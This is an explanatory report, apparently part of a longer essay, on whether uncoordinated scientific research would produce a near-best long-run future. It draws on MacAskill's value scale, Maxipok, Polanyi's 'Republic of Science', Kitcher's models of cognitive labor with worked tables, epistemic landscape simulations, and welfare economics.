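# Would uncoordinated research lead to the best possible long-run future?

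## What the claim says and what it assumes

Scientific and technical research has no overall director. Governments, universities, companies and foundations pay for many thousands of separate *research programs*, which in this report means lines of inquiry or development with their own goals, standards and funding. One laboratory tries to store more energy in a kilogram of battery, another tries to find out how a virus gets into a cell, and a group of economists tests auction rules. Researchers mostly pick problems that interest people in their own field, judge results by that field's standards, and compete for money and esteem within it. Hardly anyone has the job of looking after the *overall picture*, which in this report means the combined effect of all research programs' results on humanity's long-run prospects.

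Suppose that for centuries every research program, in every field, succeeds by its own standards. Batteries get lighter, virologists find the mechanisms they were looking for, and auctions raise more money. An optimist might claim that the long-run future would then be about as good as humanity could have made it, although nobody had aimed at that result. Philosophers, economists and historians of technology have long argued over parts of this claim, usually without treating them as parts of one question.

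### A scale for futures

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a scale for how close a future comes to the best. It considers all the ways the future might go, weighted by how likely each is. A *best feasible future* is at the 99.99th percentile of value, so about one in ten thousand futures drawn at random would be at least as good. A *near-best future*, also called a eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

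Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define percentages of value. They assign 0 to human extinction with no morally valuable successor, and 1 to a best feasible future. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. It is worth 0.1 if getting it for certain is only as good as a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

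The method works only for moral views that can compare any two prospects and meet the other standard conditions of expected utility theory (transitivity, continuity and independence). Some serious views don't meet these conditions, for instance because they treat certain outcomes as incomparable. Non-consequentialist views can meet them, since someone who won't lie even to bring about a better outcome can still say which outcome is better. The scale also doesn't assume that there are objective moral facts. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Introducing Better Futures* that people who deny such facts can read "the correct view" as whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection.

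The scale runs up to the best feasible future, so a world can be far better than ours and still score near the bottom. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They bargain instead of fighting wars, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Many people would picture paradise this way. But if value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, a society around one star achieves almost none of the value that a civilisation spread over many galaxies could. The society could also score low because of mistakes its happy inhabitants may not notice. They might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should, or they might have built their world around a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well.

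Anyone who scores common-sense utopia well below 0.5 has to prefer a 60% chance of a eutopia, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this preference is not intuitively obvious. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) report an opposing intuition, that no future seems so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. That intuition puts the score of common-sense utopia above 0.001, which is still a very low minimum, but a view on which a future's value grows in proportion to its size puts the score even lower. So the score of a safe and pleasant future depends heavily on moral theory, and so does any estimate of how rare near-best futures are.

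### What the optimist is claiming

The strong claim is that research carried on without regard for the overall picture would lead to a near-best future, one worth 0.9 or more. People often make two weaker claims alongside it, that the future would be better than today and that it would contain more good than bad. Someone can accept both and reject the strong claim, since a world worth 0.05 might be richer, healthier and kinder than the present one.

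The usual evidence for optimism about research (vaccines, cheap light, longer lives) bears on whether things get better, not on whether they become as good as possible. Even the claim that things have improved is disputed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Industrial farming is a hard case for optimists because research on breeding, feed and veterinary drugs helped make it possible, and each of those programs succeeded by its own standards.

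Michael Aird made a similar distinction in Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of open questions he compiled in 2020 for people who put the long-term future first. He separates "ok" futures, which avoid existential catastrophe (extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), from especially excellent ones. He then asks how likely self-interest alone is to lead to good trajectories by default and, separately, how much influence altruism will have by default. Aird doesn't answer these questions, but the first is close to the optimist's, since uncoordinated research consists mostly of people pursuing their own ends within their own fields.

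"Uncoordinated" also needs defining, because researchers coordinate all the time. They read one another's papers, drop problems that others have solved, share instruments and answer to referees. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that this kind of mutual adjustment, with nobody directing it, served science better than any plan could. Some coordination is much tighter. Thousands of physicists can plan one experiment together without any of them considering what physics does to the world's long-run prospects. The optimist can allow all of this. Here, "uncoordinated" means that nobody chooses, delays or abandons work because of the combined effect of all research. Moorhouse and MacAskill impose much the same condition when they ask how many futures would be mostly-great "assuming no serious, coordinated efforts" to promote the best outcomes overall.

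### Six premises

No single author defends the strong claim from start to finish. An argument for it has to borrow from the philosophy of science, the economics of innovation, the history of technology, liberal political thought and recent writing on the far future. It needs something like these six premises:

1. Researchers who follow their own judgement advance knowledge well.
2. Rewards draw effort to the work that is most valuable.
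3. The order in which discoveries arrive matters little to where humanity ends up.
4. People correct mistakes before the mistakes become permanent.
5. People keep the power to choose how to use the capabilities that research gives them.
6. Near-best futures are either common, or people reach them by pursuing the aims they actually have.

Each premise fills a gap that the earlier ones leave open. A field can be excellent at producing knowledge and still spend its effort on questions of little worth, so the optimist must also assume that rewards track value. Even if they tracked it perfectly, there would be trouble if a weapon arrived thirty years before the defence against it. People will also make errors, whatever the order of discovery, and the damage stays limited only while somebody can still undo them. Undoing an error requires people who are free to act on what they have learned, and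 competition may remove that freedom, as when every firm or state adopts a technology that all of them would rather do without. Even if all of this goes well, a free, secure and well-informed humanity could still choose a future worth 0.05.

The last premise allows for two ways to reach a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to an expedition sailing for an uninhabited island. The ship may arrive because the island is big and close by, or because the crew navigates well. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in their series, gives the example of flight, a narrow target that natural selection hit more than once. An outcome that is rare among the possibilities can therefore still be likely if some process pushes towards it.

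*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) describes two candidates for such a process in human societies. In one, people who want the best for themselves bargain with one another and so create a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people hold broadly altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good. The bargaining process fits uncoordinated research better, since nobody has to think about the world as a whole. It also depends more on luck, because what people want for themselves would have to coincide with what makes the future near-best.

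The weaker claims assume much less. For the future to be better than today, it may be enough that useful knowledge keeps growing and no irreversible disaster occurs.

### What hangs on the answer

Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) is an early book-length argument for caring about the long-run future. He argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and that some present actions can shift its course by more than a ridiculously small amount (making it one millionth better would count). He concludes that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop. He calls the thesis unconventional and his support for it speculative, and he does not claim great confidence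 in it.

Beckstead distinguishes achievements that only speed up development from those that change its trajectory, and this distinction applies directly to research. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. But the framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to alter. The QWERTY keyboard is a smaller example of a lasting choice, which survives because so many people learned to type on it. The optimist's premise about order looks safe if nearly all research is like the light bulb, but less safe the more of it resembles the Constitution.

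Speed can matter as well, as Beckstead illustrates with a rough calculation. He supposes that the next century holds a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, that such a war has a 1% chance of becoming a major nuclear war, and that a major nuclear war has a 1% chance of ending humanity. If faster development shortened this dangerous period from 100 years to 99, and so cut the danger by a hundredth, the chance of extinction would fall by one in a hundred million. With ten billion expected years of civilisation at stake, that reduction is worth a hundred years of civilisation. Beckstead grants that someone else could produce an equally rough calculation in which faster progress loses a hundred years, but he doubts that the effects cancel out.

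Beckstead writes that nobody knows how far or how positively the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach into the far future. The strong claim amounts to a very favourable guess about this. In the optimist's favour, he suggests that it might not help if everyone were always thinking about the far future, just as a financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade. Focusing narrowly on one's own field could be such a rule, but somebody would still have to check that it works, which would take much longer than checking a trader's rule.

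To show how much the answer matters, MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors: the chance that we survive this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless, and the value of the future if we do. The table shows how much the expected value would rise if one factor were raised to its maximum and the other stayed the same. The first two rows use MacAskill's illustrative figures, and the last applies the same arithmetic to a world in which the strong claim is true.

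| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a best feasible future given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In the first row, which MacAskill says is close to his own view, there is 36 times as much to gain from making surviving futures better as from making survival more likely. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival. In the last row the priority is reversed, because if survival makes a near-best future almost certain, little besides survival needs work. These figures measure only the room for improvement. MacAskill thinks progress on improving futures may well be harder, and he considers this the strongest argument against his position.

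### Are futures all or nothing?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Maxipok* principle fits the last row. Under this rule of thumb, people who act for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the main defence of Maxipok is an assumption they call *Dichotomy*. Under Dichotomy, however people act, the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution, concentrated near zero and around some high value, with little in between.

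To show what goes wrong if Dichotomy is false, they break an action's effect into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing useful, and K₀ the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities after the action. Counting catastrophe as zero, the change in expected value is

P₁K₁ − P₀K₀ = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

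The term (P₁ − P₀)K₀ is the value the action gains by making catastrophe less likely, and P₁(K₁ − K₀) is the value it gains or loses by changing the quality of the futures that escape catastrophe. Suppose small terrorist groups can build weapons able to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. If there are no other risks and K₀ is 1, the government adds 0.01 through safety and subtracts 0.05 through quality, a net loss of 0.04. A follower of Maxipok would still vote for it because it lowers the risk of extinction.

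MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy. One is close to the strong claim. Bostrom suggested that many "sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come near enough. MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. He might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid hearing the arguments. A cleverer version is that people's appetite for personal comfort is limited but their moral ambitions are not, so very rich people would end up spending nearly all their wealth on doing good. But some selfish appetites are also unlimited, such as the wish to own as much as possible, and moral ambitions can be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a civilisation that builds endless temples to its favoured god.

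Another defence is that value has a low ceiling, so almost any decent civilisation gets close to it. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to approach but high enough that the world has not already reached it. Badness also seems to have no matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims looks roughly ten times as bad. With about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minute chance of a cosmos full of suffering would then outweigh everything good, and extinction would start to look preferable, which Maxipok's supporters did not intend.

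The remaining defence requires that the best uses of resources be worth, on average, more than a thousand times as much as other likely uses that do some good. A society that put its resources to the best uses would then have an enormously good future, and any other society would get almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this assumption. In its favour, some people report moments of ecstasy for which they would give up years of life. Against it, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly.

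Two further arguments apply whichever defence one favours. The first is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future, with some using them very well and others poorly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. The second is that someone who gives some credence to a two-humped distribution and some to a smooth one should expect a mixture of the two, which has plenty of probability in the middle. The first argument is stronger. MacAskill and Assadi concede that the second is too quick, because it fails if the best futures are much better when Dichotomy is true than when it is false, and how to compare value across moral theories in that way is widely disputed.

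A supporter of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and say that the effects of everything short of extinction fade in time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that extinction is no more likely this century than *lock-in*, a state of affairs that later generations cannot change. They point to advanced AI that could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and to star systems that their first owners could defend against almost any attacker. These mechanisms are plausible, but the probability is their own judgement.

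Either Dichotomy or the strong claim could be true while the other is false. Uncoordinated research might reach a near-best future by default, while some heavy-handed intervention, such as that world government, would have left humanity with half as much value. The strong claim would then be true and Dichotomy false. Alternatively, the best uses of resources might be a thousand times better than the rest, and uncoordinated research might never find them. Dichotomy would then be true, because futures would be all or nothing, as Bostrom's rule requires, but the strong claim would be false. Even a rich, free and peaceful society that had solved every problem its researchers set themselves would be in the cluster of futures with near-zero value.

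## How researchers coordinate without a plan

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) is the best-known defence of the optimist's first premise, that researchers who follow their own judgement advance knowledge well. Polanyi, a former professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, was arguing against colleagues who wanted public authorities to direct research towards public needs.

### Peas and jigsaw puzzles

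Polanyi starts with people who share a task without coordinating. Women shelling peas together would shell just as many if each worked in a separate room, and a team of chess players would win as many games apart as together. But if scientists could no longer learn what other scientists had found, each would carry on for a while with the problems already in hand, then run out of good ones, and science would stop. So scientists must already be coordinating, although each chooses problems freely. They do it by mutual adjustment, each responding to the results that others have published.

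He then asks how a large group could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, they make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. If every helper gets a complete copy of the puzzle, the group does little better than its best member would alone. They finish fastest if they all build one puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others see which moves it makes possible, and whoever is best placed makes the next one. A supervisor who dictated every move would reduce the group's ability to that of a single person.

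Nobody knows in advance what science will discover, so it can only proceed step by step, and Polanyi thinks it does best when the most competent person decides each step. He concludes that self-coordination is the most efficient possible way to organise scientific progress, and that central direction would bring it "virtually to a standstill".

The jigsaw analogy is a good argument against a supervisor who dictates every move, but a poor one against lighter guidance, such as a sponsor who notices that nobody is working on the sky and offers to pay someone to do it. Unlike research, a jigsaw also has only one solution and no pieces that can hurt anyone, so the helpers never have a reason to leave a piece out.

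### How scientists judge one another's work

Mutual adjustment requires researchers to know which results to trust and which problems deserve their time. In a market, prices carry such information and also give people a reason to act on it. Scientists get the information from publications, and Polanyi thinks professional standards supply the motive. A contribution has to be plausible given what scientists already believe, scientifically valuable, and original enough to surprise other experts. Its scientific value depends on its accuracy, its importance for the wider system of theory and the interest of its subject. The demand for plausibility makes scientists conform and the demand for originality makes them dissent, and he thinks science needs both.

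No one can apply these standards to all of science, but specialists can usually judge neighbouring fields, and the specialists there can judge fields further off. These overlaps in competence connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine, and they keep standards roughly uniform across science.

Funders can also use uniform standards to decide where to put their money. If astronomy journals accept much weaker papers than chemistry journals, too much effort is going into astronomy. Funders should move grants from fields where they buy little scientific merit to the "growing points" where they buy more. On this account, it doesn't matter whether the money comes from one ministry or a hundred private benefactors, as long as they follow scientific opinion.

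Polanyi offers a historical example as proof. In the summer of 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin signed a memorandum asking the Royal Society to list neglected subjects, so that British universities could fill the gaps. Committees of specialists drew up the lists. Polanyi helped to write the one for chemistry and found it vague and trivial, and Darwin himself called the reports "rather disappointing". A year later the Society sent the universities a circular letter, which seems to have had almost no effect. Polanyi thought universities would do better to appoint the ablest candidate, whatever their speciality. Manchester had filled its physics chair this way, appointing Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett in turn. Each of them worked in what was then a rare branch of physics.

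He says this episode showed that a central authority cannot effectively improve on spontaneous growth. That seems far too strong a conclusion to draw from a single advisory exercise. At least one of the advisers thought it pointless from the start, and the universities mostly ignored the advice, so nobody found out whether filling the gaps would have helped.

The argument also has conditions that much research fails to meet. Researchers have to publish, since nobody can adjust to a result they haven't seen. Yet companies keep trade secrets, armies classify their work, and some fission physicists held back papers before the Second World War. Scientific opinion also has to be sound. Polanyi grants that it can suppress original work for a time, but he thinks it was right in the example he gives. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it astonishing amounts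 of energy. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe them or bother to repeat them. Polanyi says they missed nothing, though an outsider in 1947 would have had trouble telling whether the physicists were showing good judgment or prejudice.

Polanyi also sets aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories, so his argument covers mainly academic science. But the optimist needs a premise about research programs of every kind.

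His claim is about maximising the advancement of science, and nothing in his list of scientific merits concerns what a discovery will do to people. He openly calls the practical benefits "incidental".

### Bernal, Polanyi and the uses of relativity

Many British scientists of the 1930s and 1940s found that attitude irresponsible. Their best-known spokesman, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that research was badly organised, that too much of it served profit and war, and that planned science could do far more for human welfare. Polanyi does not name Bernal, but he summarises the planners' argument that because science affects the whole of society, and public authorities are responsible for public welfare, those authorities should direct research instead of leaving it to individuals who pursue their own interests. In January 1943 the Association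 of Scientific Workers filled a large London hall with supporters of this view, who declared that research would no longer be an end in itself. Reports of successful Soviet planning had encouraged them.

Polanyi thought the aim "impossible and indeed nonsensical", and he illustrated why with his own failure to predict an application of science. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the *Brains Trust*, a BBC discussion programme, about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, converting mass into energy in accordance with Einstein's equation E = mc². If they couldn't foresee this in 1945, Einstein certainly couldn't have when he began work around the turn of the century, because a dozen or more major discoveries were still needed before anyone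 could build a bomb.

Polanyi takes the story to show that nobody can steer research by its uses. It is equally good evidence that unsteered research can produce a weapon that nobody in the field had planned for. Einstein chose his problem the way Polanyi recommends, and other physicists adjusted to his results. The work could hardly have gone better by the standards of scientific merit, but those standards don't measure whether research makes the world safer.

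The story is weaker evidence about prediction than Polanyi thought. By January 1945 many thousands of people were working on the bomb, and the leading scientists among them knew what it was for. Polanyi and Russell were unaware of this use partly because the project was secret. A use that nobody could have guessed in 1905 had become an engineering goal by the early 1940s, and a government directed the final stage of the research very successfully. So a planner could accept everything Polanyi says about Einstein and still expect to direct work on malaria or artillery, where the use is already clear.

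Polanyi also writes, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His example is the Soviet Union, which stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. But a government that can stop a whole branch of research can affect what science as a whole discovers, even if it can't choose what the surviving branches will find. His remark is therefore a better objection to steering science towards good discoveries than to preventing bad ones.

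### Why a community shouldn't agree too soon

Polanyi assumes that if each scientist makes the best contribution they can, the community does as well as possible. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, doubted this. He imagined that one experiment in 1787 shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, to 51–49 in favour of Lavoisier's new chemistry. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all change sides as soon as they hear the news, and nobody is left working on a theory that still has almost an even chance of being true. Anyone who cared about eventually finding the truth would prefer some chemists to be slower or more stubborn.

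The theory of continental drift is a real example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, which benefited geology.

In Kitcher's simplest model, N researchers choose between two methods for solving a problem, and at most one method can work. If n people use method i, their chance of success is

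pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the method's promise (its chance of working if it had unlimited effort) and k measures how quickly extra people raise the chance. When method 1 is the more promising, the community does best to give it

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

people and to put the rest on method 2. It should divide its effort whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, so division makes sense if there are plenty of researchers, if the methods respond quickly to effort, or if the two are about equally promising. Researchers who judge the methods only on their merits will all choose method 1, whatever the formula recommends.

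Suppose ten scientists choose between two approaches, A and B. Exactly one is right, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If n scientists work on the right one, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Success brings one prize, which everyone on that approach is equally likely to win.

| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that the group succeeds | Each A scientist's chance of the prize | Each B scientist's chance of the prize |
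|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% | 6.99% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 84.9% | 7.76% | 15.00% |
| 8 | 2 | 92.2% | 8.72% | 11.25% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% | 9.92% | 8.75% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% | 11.48% | 7.03% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% | 13.56% | 5.81% |

If all ten choose A, they succeed about 70% of the time, because whenever B is right they have nobody on it. The best split is 6 to 4, which gives 97.0%. (Kitcher's formula, with k equal to ln 2, gives 5.6 people on A.)

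Now suppose that the scientists care only about the prize. With everyone on A, each has a 7% chance of winning it, and the first to switch to B would have a 15% chance. More follow until seven scientists are on A and three on B. At that point, switching would lower anyone's chance, from 9.92% to 7.03% for a scientist on A and from 8.75% to 8.72% for one on B, so everyone stays put. The group now has a 95.7% chance of success, only 1.3 percentage points below the best it could do, although nobody was trying to divide the work sensibly.

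The small loss arises because the choice that helps a scientist can hurt the group. When six scientists work on A and four on B, one who moves from B to A gets an equal share in a success that her new colleagues would probably have had without her. Her chance of the prize rises from 7.03% to 9.92%, but the group's chance of success falls from 97.0% to 95.7%.

The loss isn't always small. Kitcher's favourable result depends on methods responding quickly to effort and on the weaker one not being too unpromising. Suppose the problem is harder, so that n people on the right approach succeed with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The best split is seven people on A and three on B, which gives a 70.0% chance of success. But prize-seekers all stay on A and have only a 62.5% chance, because anyone who left for B alone would have a 6.0% chance of the prize instead of 6.2%. Self-interest produces the same crowding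 here as pure devotion to the better-supported approach.

Kitcher finds a similar trap where a method is nearly useless until enough people work on it. One researcher who leaves the popular method then achieves almost nothing, so a large community may never split between methods. He suggests that laboratory directors can help, because a director who switches methods brings her whole team. He applies the same reasoning to theories. If scientists want to be remembered as early supporters of the theory that is eventually accepted, they can end up divided among the theories roughly in proportion to each one's probability.

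One objection is that real scientists don't know these probabilities. He replies that philosophers of science idealise in the same way whenever they put numbers on evidence, and that researchers do have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method. This reply is fair if the aim is to show that selfish motives could help, but it isn't enough to show that they do help in any actual field.

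Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) applies the same kind of reasoning to an actual institution. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close rivals were. Strevens explains the rule as a way to divide resources among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. This explanation is most convincing where a second discovery would add little, as in the race to find the structure of DNA. But it requires a measure of each discovery's value to society, and scientists give credit according to what they think of a result, which may have little to do with its eventual effects.

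Credit rules and director-led laboratories are institutions, and a community is not guaranteed to have the right ones. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good distribution of effort depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. Kitcher would find it highly surprising if existing institutions were optimal, since they grew out of proposals by people with quite different aims.

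### Searching without a map

In these models, researchers know how promising each approach is before they choose. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead simulates researchers who find out only by trying. The simulation uses a grid of 10,201 squares, each representing one way of investigating a topic. A square's height represents the significance of the truths a researcher would discover there. Most of the grid is flat, except for two hills that researchers can't see from a distance.

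Each simulated scientist followed one of three rules. "Controls" tried to climb and ignored everyone else. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, and "mavericks" avoided those squares. Ten controls found both summits in 95% of runs, but often took thousands of rounds. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs. Ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs, after an average of 80 rounds.

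In the most striking result, adding ten mavericks to a community of 400 followers raised the share of valuable squares explored in 500 rounds from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought that the mavericks were getting followers unstuck and leading them to better squares. They tentatively concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks, since being a maverick is probably expensive.

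Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the program did not match the published rules. On flat ground the controls stood still 98% of the time. An isolated follower would move back and forth between the same two squares forever, because the code allowed a move to a visited square of equal height where the published rule required a higher one. With the code corrected, ten followers found both summits in 79% of runs, ten mavericks in 75%, and ten controls in every run.

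The benefit of mixing also disappeared. Alexander and colleagues counted the two groups' discoveries separately and found that the mavericks accounted for the entire gain. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable squares without any mavericks present and 21% with fifty mavericks present.

They also questioned whether lessons from such a simple landscape apply generally. In a further model, each scientist holds a long list of yes-or-no beliefs, and the value of each belief depends on several others. Copying a colleague's successful change of mind made no real difference where those dependencies followed no pattern, because a change that suits one set of beliefs may not suit another. Copying helped a great deal where similar sets of beliefs had similar value. In one such case, with 96 beliefs, it cut the average search from 989 rounds to 215. Polanyi's helpers gain so much from watching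 one another because a piece that fits for one fits for all. Some research is probably like that, but usually nobody knows in advance which research is.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, agreed that the 2009 model rested on implausible choices, but found that in her own landscape model, with one restriction, a community does gain from having some scientists who explore and others who follow up. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the 2009 results in another programming language and also reported that small changes to the agents' rules can matter a great deal. A successful replication confirms that a model's rules produce the reported results, but not that scientists follow those rules.

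In another model, seeing more of one another's work can lead scientists to choose the worse method. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and move to whichever method looks better. Densely connected communities agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often, because a run of bad luck with the better one could make everyone abandon it at once. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a wider range of settings and found that this result holds only for difficult problems, such as those where the two methods differ little or each scientist has little data.

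These simulations don't identify a mix of researchers or a pattern of communication that works on every landscape. This is also a problem for a central planner, who would need to know the shape of the landscape to choose the right mix. The optimist can fairly say that this ignorance favours letting people try different things, but it is more a reason to doubt planners than to think that unplanned research is close to the best possible.

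### What the optimum leaves out

The first premise holds in a modest form. Scientists who publish and share sound standards can build on one another's work without a director, and under favourable conditions even selfish scientists can come close to the best division of effort for making a discovery. But these models don't address which discoveries are worth making. In the ten-scientist example, every figure in the table would be the same whether A and B were two ways of designing a vaccine or two ways of making a virus more lethal.

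At the end of his paper, Kitcher argues that a community has goals besides knowledge, so it first has to decide how much effort to devote to knowledge. It can then divide that effort among fields, and then within each field. His models address this last decision.

Kitcher took up the wider question in later work on what he called "well-ordered science". Roughly, well-ordered science pursues the questions that representatives of the public would choose together after learning what research could achieve and what other people need. This makes Bernal's concern for welfare democratic, and it doesn't require a ministry to predict the uses of a theory like relativity. But it is a standard for judging a research agenda, and scientists competing for priority have no particular reason to meet it. Magnus (2007) objects that both of Kitcher's accounts, the early one and this one, run into trouble because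 they assign science a function. The optimist can't easily avoid assigning one too, since the strong claim is about what research does for humanity's future.

Polanyi comes closest to the strong claim at the end of his essay, where he moves from science to society. In his ideal free society, people know the public interest only in fragments and achieve it through individual initiatives aimed at fragmentary problems. He admits that such a society can look "adrift, irresponsible, selfish, apparently chaotic", but accepts this as necessary for self-improvement. However, physicists agree fairly well on what counts as good physics, while a whole society has no comparable agreement on what counts as improvement. Without such agreement, people can keep adjusting to one another's results indefinitely and get no closer to a good outcome.

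In a footnote, he suggests that overlapping competence could also be used outside science. Governments have to compare projects that nobody can value in money, and a network of officials who each understood a few neighbouring departments might rank them better than any central office could. Such a network could in principle compare research programs by their effects on humanity's long-run prospects. It would need people in every field who could judge those effects and had some reason to try, but physicists, for example, don't become professors by judging them well.

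## Whether rewards draw research in the right direction

Companies pay for most of the research in rich countries, and their researchers have to satisfy customers and shareholders more than referees. A company's main reward is profit, so the optimist's second premise, that rewards draw effort to the most valuable work, depends largely on whether the pursuit of profit leads companies to that work.

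### How prices guide research

The classic argument that profit is a good guide comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that economic planning should be left to many individuals rather than one authority, because no authority could gather the scattered knowledge that good plans need, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, although hardly any of them know why.

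Research responds to prices too. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, describes Walker Hanlon's study of British cotton mills during the American Civil War. When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, the mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines couldn't handle well. Inventors then patented many improvements to spinning, with no similar increase in weaving or outside textiles. Modern drug companies also respond to the market. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn estimated in 2004 that a 1% larger market for a type of drug increases the number of new non-generic drugs by about 4%.

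The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a much broader case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He claims that innovation in a market is in effect philanthropic, because innovators keep only about 2% of the economic value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. He takes the figure, without a citation, from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated it for American business between 1948 and 2001. The claim fits the history well, since technology has been a major cause of rising prosperity for 250 years, and most of the people it enriched had no contact with inventors and weren't trying to increase general wealth.

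But the figure is an average over inventions that people made, so we can't tell from it whether other inventions would have been worth more. It also leaves out harm to people who weren't customers. And it creates a problem for Andreessen, because inventors who expect to keep so little of the benefit may not develop worthwhile inventions. If an invention would cost $10 million to develop and bring society $100 million, an inventor who expects to keep 2% of that benefit would expect only $2 million, and so wouldn't start.

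### What the welfare theorem requires

The first welfare theorem in economics is a precise version of the idea that self-interest can serve everyone. It assumes that everything people care about has a market and a price, that buyers and sellers take prices as given, and that people always want a little more of something. Under these conditions, when supply equals demand in every market, the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no feasible change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

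To prove this, suppose another arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new goods must cost more than her income at current prices, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's must cost at least their whole income, because anyone who could live equally well for less would have spent the difference on something more they wanted. So the new goods cost more in total than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value of what people own plus the profits of firms, and firms already make as much profit as they can. The economy therefore can't produce goods worth more than that income, so the new arrangement is impossible.

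The optimist needs much more than Pareto efficiency. If one family owns nearly everything and everyone else barely survives, the outcome may still be efficient, since helping the others would leave the family with less. The theorem also takes people's wants as given, though competition may change them over generations. So the theorem would not establish a near-best future even if research met all its conditions, and research violates several of them.

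One condition of the first welfare theorem, which says when competitive markets are efficient, is that everything people care about has a price. Research doesn't meet this condition because, as Richard Nelson stressed in a 1959 article on basic research, knowledge also benefits people who didn't pay for it. A firm that discovers how a class of molecules behaves helps its competitors and firms in other industries. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that information is hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge its value without seeing it, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Patents help inventors charge for their work, but they break another condition of the theorem, since a patent holder can set a price instead of taking one. Letting one more person use an idea costs nothing, so any price for it turns away people who would have benefited.

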